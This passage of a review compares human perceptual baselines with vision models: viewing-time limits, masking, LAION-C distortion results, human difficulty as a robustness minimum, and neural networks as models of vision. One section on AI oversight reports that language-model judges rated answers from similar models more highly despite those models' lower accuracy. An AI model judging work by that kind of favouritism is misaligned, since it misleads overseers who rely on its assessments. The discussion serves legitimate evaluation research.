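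Besides limiting processing time, an 80 ms exposure is too short for people to move their eyes, so they see sharply only where they are already looking, while a network receives the whole image equally sharp. Mayo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by cropping each image around its object, but that isn't possible when finding the object is part of the task.

Limiting visual information also affects people and models differently. Kang and colleagues reduced the image detail available to one VLM, Qwen2.5-7B, until its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Its errors became more like those of people who viewed the images freely, rather than those of people who had only a glimpse.

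The argument for limiting people's viewing time is weakest for models that make more than one pass. The models in *VisualNeedle* could crop an image repeatedly, and GPT-5.4 did so eleven times per question on average. Other models generate reasoning before they answer. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* also proposes limiting people's viewing time, but to test whether people who can't search start to make the same errors as the models. That would help explain the models' errors but wouldn't make the comparison fairer.

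Even a comparison that seems fair may not reveal a lasting difference between people and networks. Firestone's main example of a fair comparison was judging whether two shapes are the same, which people learn from a few examples and nine networks could barely learn at all. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks to high accuracy on all 23 problems in the test that included this task. They used 28,000 training examples and networks pretrained on ImageNet, so people may still learn more efficiently. But people also bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how efficiently each learns.

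Researchers can also err in the other direction by assuming that people perform better than they do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and argues that researchers have examined machine scores far more sceptically than human ones. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes the related criticism that researchers often doubt whether a language model's success reflects real ability, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having the ability.

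Human scores also measure performance under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on abstract visual puzzles, cautions that different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample could have changed its average score. It suggests that whether anyone can solve a puzzle may be a more durable measure. A benchmark can report both the average person's accuracy and the share of items that at least one person got right, if it labels them clearly. That share rises with the number of people tested, and it includes lucky guesses when there are only a few answer options.

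Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard comparison for VLMs because most VLMs receive the question with the image, and because people agreed with one another most in this condition. This is a sensible default for claims about how well a model answers questions. A brief, masked exposure is better for comparing feedforward networks with what people can recognise at a glance. A study that uses both conditions should use the same items in each, so that the effect of viewing time isn't mixed up with differences between images.

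### Checklist for a human baseline

| Choice | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Set no time limit for general comparisons with VLMs, and use brief exposures to study single glances | Intended and measured durations, and how long people looked if they could choose |
| Mask | Follow brief exposures with a mask if the aim is to limit further processing | Its type, onset and duration, or that there was none |
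| Question order | Show people the question first if the model receives it with the image | When the question appeared and whether it stayed visible |
| Image size | Check that people can make out the relevant detail | Size on the screen, viewing distance, pixels shown and the model's input size |
| Response options | Give people and models the same options and scoring | The number of options and the accuracy expected from guessing |
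| Observers per item | Use more people if results for single items matter | The number per item, their agreement, and whether the score is an average or a majority vote |
| Payment | Pay a fair hourly rate and test it in a pilot | The rate, any bonus for correct answers, and how people were recruited and excluded |
| Zooming | Allow it for both people and models, or for neither | The tools available and how often each side used them |

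The number of observers needed depends on the study's purpose. *HumanVQA* has a median of six observers per item, which is enough to estimate average accuracy over 960 items, but the estimated accuracy for a single item can have a standard error of 20 percentage points.

Payment affects effort, and a bonus for correct answers may encourage people to look longer. *HumanVQA* paid its online participants $14 an hour and included eight attention checks. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to test whether people understand the task, whether it is too tiring and whether the pay is fair. They also advise against using research team members as participants.

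The report should also describe any instructions and practice the participants received. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often receive instructions and practice trials while models get no examples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for the participants' qualifications, the resources they could use and any differences between the human and AI tests. These requirements also apply to image tests, especially those that need expertise, such as reading X-rays.

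## Should human perception set the standard for robustness?

Researchers still have to decide how to use a human baseline, even when it has been measured carefully. They use human perception in four ways, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

| Use | What researchers ask about a model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | Does it recognise whatever people can? | The requirement that Hu and colleagues set for safety-critical systems |
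| Measuring scale | How accurate is it at each level of human difficulty? | Accuracy by minimum viewing time |
| Target to imitate | Does it make the same errors as people? | Training on human labels |
| Scientific test | Does its match with people show how vision works? | Brain-Score |

### The case for calibration

A robustness test needs a correct label for every image, and for photographs those labels usually come from people. If people can't recognise the object, they can't check its label by looking. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded attacked images whose labels no longer fitted, their estimate of human accuracy rose by 6 points, to 96.46%. Their network's accuracy rose by about as much, so it remained about 17 points lower. They also fitted curves to the accuracy of networks of different sizes. On the original test, the curves levelled off near 90%, close to their estimate of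 human accuracy. A developer who aims for 100% on such a test may be trying to match wrong labels.

This argument is weaker when the label has another source. Someone who distorts a clear photograph knows what it showed, and a biopsy can confirm what a doctor could not see on a scan. The label is then reliable even if the image is unrecognisable, but the image may contain no trace of the object.

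Another advantage is that the scale stays the same as models change. A viewing time measured in 2023 still describes the same image in 2026. But developers could still train on the test images.

People who favour calibration also argue that human-like errors are easier to foresee. Drivers know that fog makes it hard to see, so they can expect a camera to struggle in it too and slow down. Many network failures can't be anticipated this way. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment in which researchers searched for camera angles at which networks failed. Most of the networks fell from 70–80% accuracy on standard photographs to below 20% at those angles, yet people can easily recognise the example images. These are not typical failure rates, because the search picked the worst angles it could find, but a person supervising such a network would have had no reason to expect the failures.

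Human vision also shows that some kinds of robustness are possible. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of up to 1% per pixel could make a person see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas, and they invite others to prove them wrong. If they are right, it is reasonable to require a network to withstand such changes, because human vision already does.

### When models beat people

A human standard seems less useful once models exceed it. The best evidence that they can do so on unfamiliar distortions comes from *LAION-C* (2025), in which Li, Klein and colleagues set out to replace ImageNet-C. They easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures like ImageNet-C's in LAION-400M, a large set of web images used to train models, so a model that handles blur well may just have seen a lot of it.

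They designed six distortions that rarely occur online and applied each at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in 16 categories, which gave about 131,000 images. They set the strengths to range from almost no effect to a level at which either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, could only guess, so the scale is calibrated partly to people and partly to a model.

Nineteen students each judged 600 images in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The warm-up used other distortions so that the students could not learn the test distortions in advance. The table compares their accuracy with that of GPT-4o and EVA-G, the highest-scoring of the models.

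| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Glitched: parts of the image and its colours shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Vertical lines: short, bent lines replace the image | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% |
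| Geometric shapes: overlapping shapes cover the image | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% |

The 55.2% in the last row is an average of the best results from six separate groups of about six people, not one person's score, because each person saw at most two of the distortions. In groups that small, who scores best also depends partly on luck.

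EVA-G beat the average person by 20 points overall, but about 94% of that lead came from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. It matched the average person on glitched images and did slightly worse on mosaics. People beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Older networks did far worse than people; a ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%.

The models may not have been recognising the objects. At the highest strength, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models relied on the background still visible. A model might identify a fish from the surrounding water, for example, but that clue would fail for a fish on a plate. Whether this counts as robustness depends on whether the background will be equally informative where the model is used.

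Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with these distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the images contain much more usable information than people extracted from them. This is a reason to keep testing accuracy on distortions so strong that people can only guess, even though *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* calls them potentially of less interest.

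Correctly classifying an image that people can't recognise can also be a fault. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji altered images heavily while keeping a model's original, correct answer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the accuracy of a separate recogniser, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people found a similar gap. Random noise of the same size made images unrecognisable faster, so the alterations had not simply destroyed the information. But a model that keeps answering "horse" through very large changes might also do so when the image no longer contains a horse.

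Even after models become more accurate than people, a human scale can still measure several things, including whether a model recognises everything people can. Higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose κ is 0.30, a typical value for *LAION-C*, between a person who recognises 47% of the images and a model that recognises 67.5%. Out of 1,000 images, the model would recognise 281 that the person missed, and the person would recognise 76 that the model missed. Because of those 76 images, the model would fail a minimum requirement to recognise whatever people can, despite being far more accurate overall.

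The scale can also show where a model's lead comes from, as it does for the three distortions above. It stops working where people do no better than chance, because two images that nobody recognises get the same difficulty score even if one is much more distorted. To compare models beyond that point, researchers need another measure, such as the physical strength of the distortion.

Superhuman models therefore undermine human accuracy as a ceiling and human errors as a target. They don't undermine human accuracy as a minimum.

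### Failures on easy images

Some of the most harmful failures may involve images that anybody can recognise, such as a photo of a pedestrian in daylight. A test that gives extra weight to hard images could hide these failures.

| System | Errors on easy images | Errors on hard images | Test that is 50% hard | Use in which 1% of images are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 20.5% | 1.39% |
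| B | 0.1% | 45% | 22.6% | 0.55% |

System A scores higher on the balanced test but fails two and a half times as often in use. In a more extreme thought experiment, Wichmann and Geirhos imagine a test set made up only of adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints. People would do about as well as usual, while a network's accuracy could fall to 0%. The pictures in *GestaltBench* are a less extreme example, since most people can find the subject and most models can't.

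The usual reply is to report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, but this works only if the test contains enough easy images. A system that makes no errors on 400 easy images could still have an error rate of up to about 0.75%, so a test of that size could easily fail to distinguish A from B. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 easy images without an error. A benchmark intended for safety decisions should therefore add hard images without removing easy ones, and its designers should search for easy images on which models fail.

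This objection applies to how a benchmark weights its images, not to measuring human difficulty. Researchers need those measurements to show that a model failed on an image people find easy.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

People often check a model's answers, and a checker who makes the same mistakes as the model will miss many of its errors. Suppose that the person and the model are equally accurate, with accuracy a, and that the person answers without seeing the model's answer. The share of the model's errors on which the person is right is

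a(1 − κ).

If a person and a model are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the person is right on 90% of the model's errors. This falls to 63% if κ, the agreement between their errors beyond chance, is 0.3, and to 36% if κ is 0.6. Training a model to err like people would therefore make people less able to catch its mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models that check other language models. They extended error consistency so that two models count as similar only if they favour the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Nine models then judged whether written answers from other models were correct, without seeing the right answer. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model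 and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65.

In a comparison of 130 language models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, a second model will become less useful for checking the first, just as people come to rely on such checks more. The results are correlational, though, and they involve neither human checkers nor images.

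The evidence on people supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. Liu and colleagues got better results from combining human and machine labels for CIFAR-10 photographs than from combining labels from two machines, whose errors were more alike. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports smaller gains from AI help on a task where the AI's errors correlated more strongly with people's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which concerns safety judgements rather than images, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model and 0.60 for two models. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have given 78–79% accuracy with a person and a model, but 75% with two models.

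A human and a model that make different errors do not necessarily do better together, because someone still has to know which of them to believe. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on forecasting tasks, current models did not naturally meet its conditions for a gain, and that prompting them to make different errors helped little. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a review of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

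Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on how correlated the errors can be before combining answers by confidence stops helping. They put this limit at about 0.2 for photographs with 16 categories. That figure should be treated with caution because their formula, which they say is exact only near chance accuracy, gives a limit of 3.2 for two observers who are 80% accurate, and no correlation can exceed 1. Their explanation in words gives 0.8 for the same case.

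The worry about shared errors is less serious for benchmarks based on viewing time, because people may still recognise a difficult image correctly if they look at it for longer. People with unlimited time recognised nearly all the rotated objects that they had often missed at 40 ms, so a patient checker could catch a model's errors on such images. The checker could even use difficulty scores to decide when to slow down. However, a moderator who glances at each picture for a second may miss the same images as the model.

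Shared errors are therefore an argument against making models imitate people, at least in systems that people will supervise, but they don't rule out describing a test set by how difficult people find its images.

### What agreement with people shows about vision

Some researchers compare models with people to find out how human vision works. Here the dispute is about what a high score proves.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that predicting a system's behaviour well proves very little about how that system works. A digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly, but the two work in completely different ways. They describe an experiment that created the same situation in a neural network. The researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs so that a patch's position gave away the category, and the network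 learned to use the patches. They then measured how much the network's responses differed for every pair of images, and correlated these differences with those in a macaque's IT cortex. When they chose suitable positions for the patches, the correlation was as high as for networks trained on ordinary photographs.

Bowers and colleagues also criticise Brain-Score for averaging over conditions that the original experiments varied on purpose, such as whether an image was a photograph or a line drawing. The rankings can also be unstable. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110.

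They want researchers to use controlled experiments that a wrong model would probably fail. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example in which the parts of an object stay the same but swap vertical positions. People then classify the object differently, but the network doesn't, which suggests that it had learned the parts but not how they fit together. *MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox of such tests, based on psychology experiments.

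Wichmann and Geirhos accept much of this. They call neural networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. They object that a model can predict well but explain little, and they warn that ranking models on one scale discourages new ideas, which usually score badly at first.

In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) disagree with Bowers and colleagues mainly about the future. They reply that any list of failures describes networks only at one point in time, since networks that once relied on texture now increasingly rely on shape. They add that for many of the psychological tests no successful traditional model exists either, at least none that can take an image as input. These are good reasons to keep working with neural networks, but it is still unsafe to infer a shared mechanism from a high score, as the pixel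 patches show.

Higher accuracy also no longer reliably brings models closer to people. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks predicted activity in monkeys' IT cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, but beyond that, more accurate networks tended to predict it worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet with several accepted labels, matched IT only about as well as a small network from 2019. Training networks to use the parts of an image that people consider important improved the match again, so building human-like models will probably require training for that directly.

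Engineers who only want to predict a model's errors don't have to settle any of this, but the pixel-patch experiment gives them reason to be cautious too, because agreement there depended on a feature of the particular images. Similarly, a link between viewing time and model errors on web photographs could weaken on factory or hospital images, or in a new generation of models, so it needs checking in each case.

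### Do calibrated scores predict failures in use?

The practical case for calibrating tests to human perception depends on whether models that do well on them also fail less often in deployment. Li et al. described *LAION-C* as a proxy for unforeseen challenges but did not compare models' scores on it with failures in any deployed system. Mayo et al. and Hu et al. also had uses such as driving in mind but tested models only on standard image collections.

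A direct test could use several systems that do the same job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading chest X-rays. Researchers would measure how difficult people find a sample of images from one site and calculate each system's accuracy at each level of difficulty. They would then count the systems' failures at other sites and check whether accuracy by difficulty level predicted those failures better than overall accuracy on the original sample or the systems' own confidence.

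The people who set the difficulty levels should resemble those who would otherwise do the job, so a study of X-rays would need radiologists. The correct answers should come from a source other than human viewing, such as follow-up diagnoses or a car's other sensors, because otherwise the study would miss failures that people also overlook. The study should analyse individual images as well as rank the systems, because with only five systems, a rank correlation of 0.8 or more between test scores and performance in use would occur by chance about 7% of the time.
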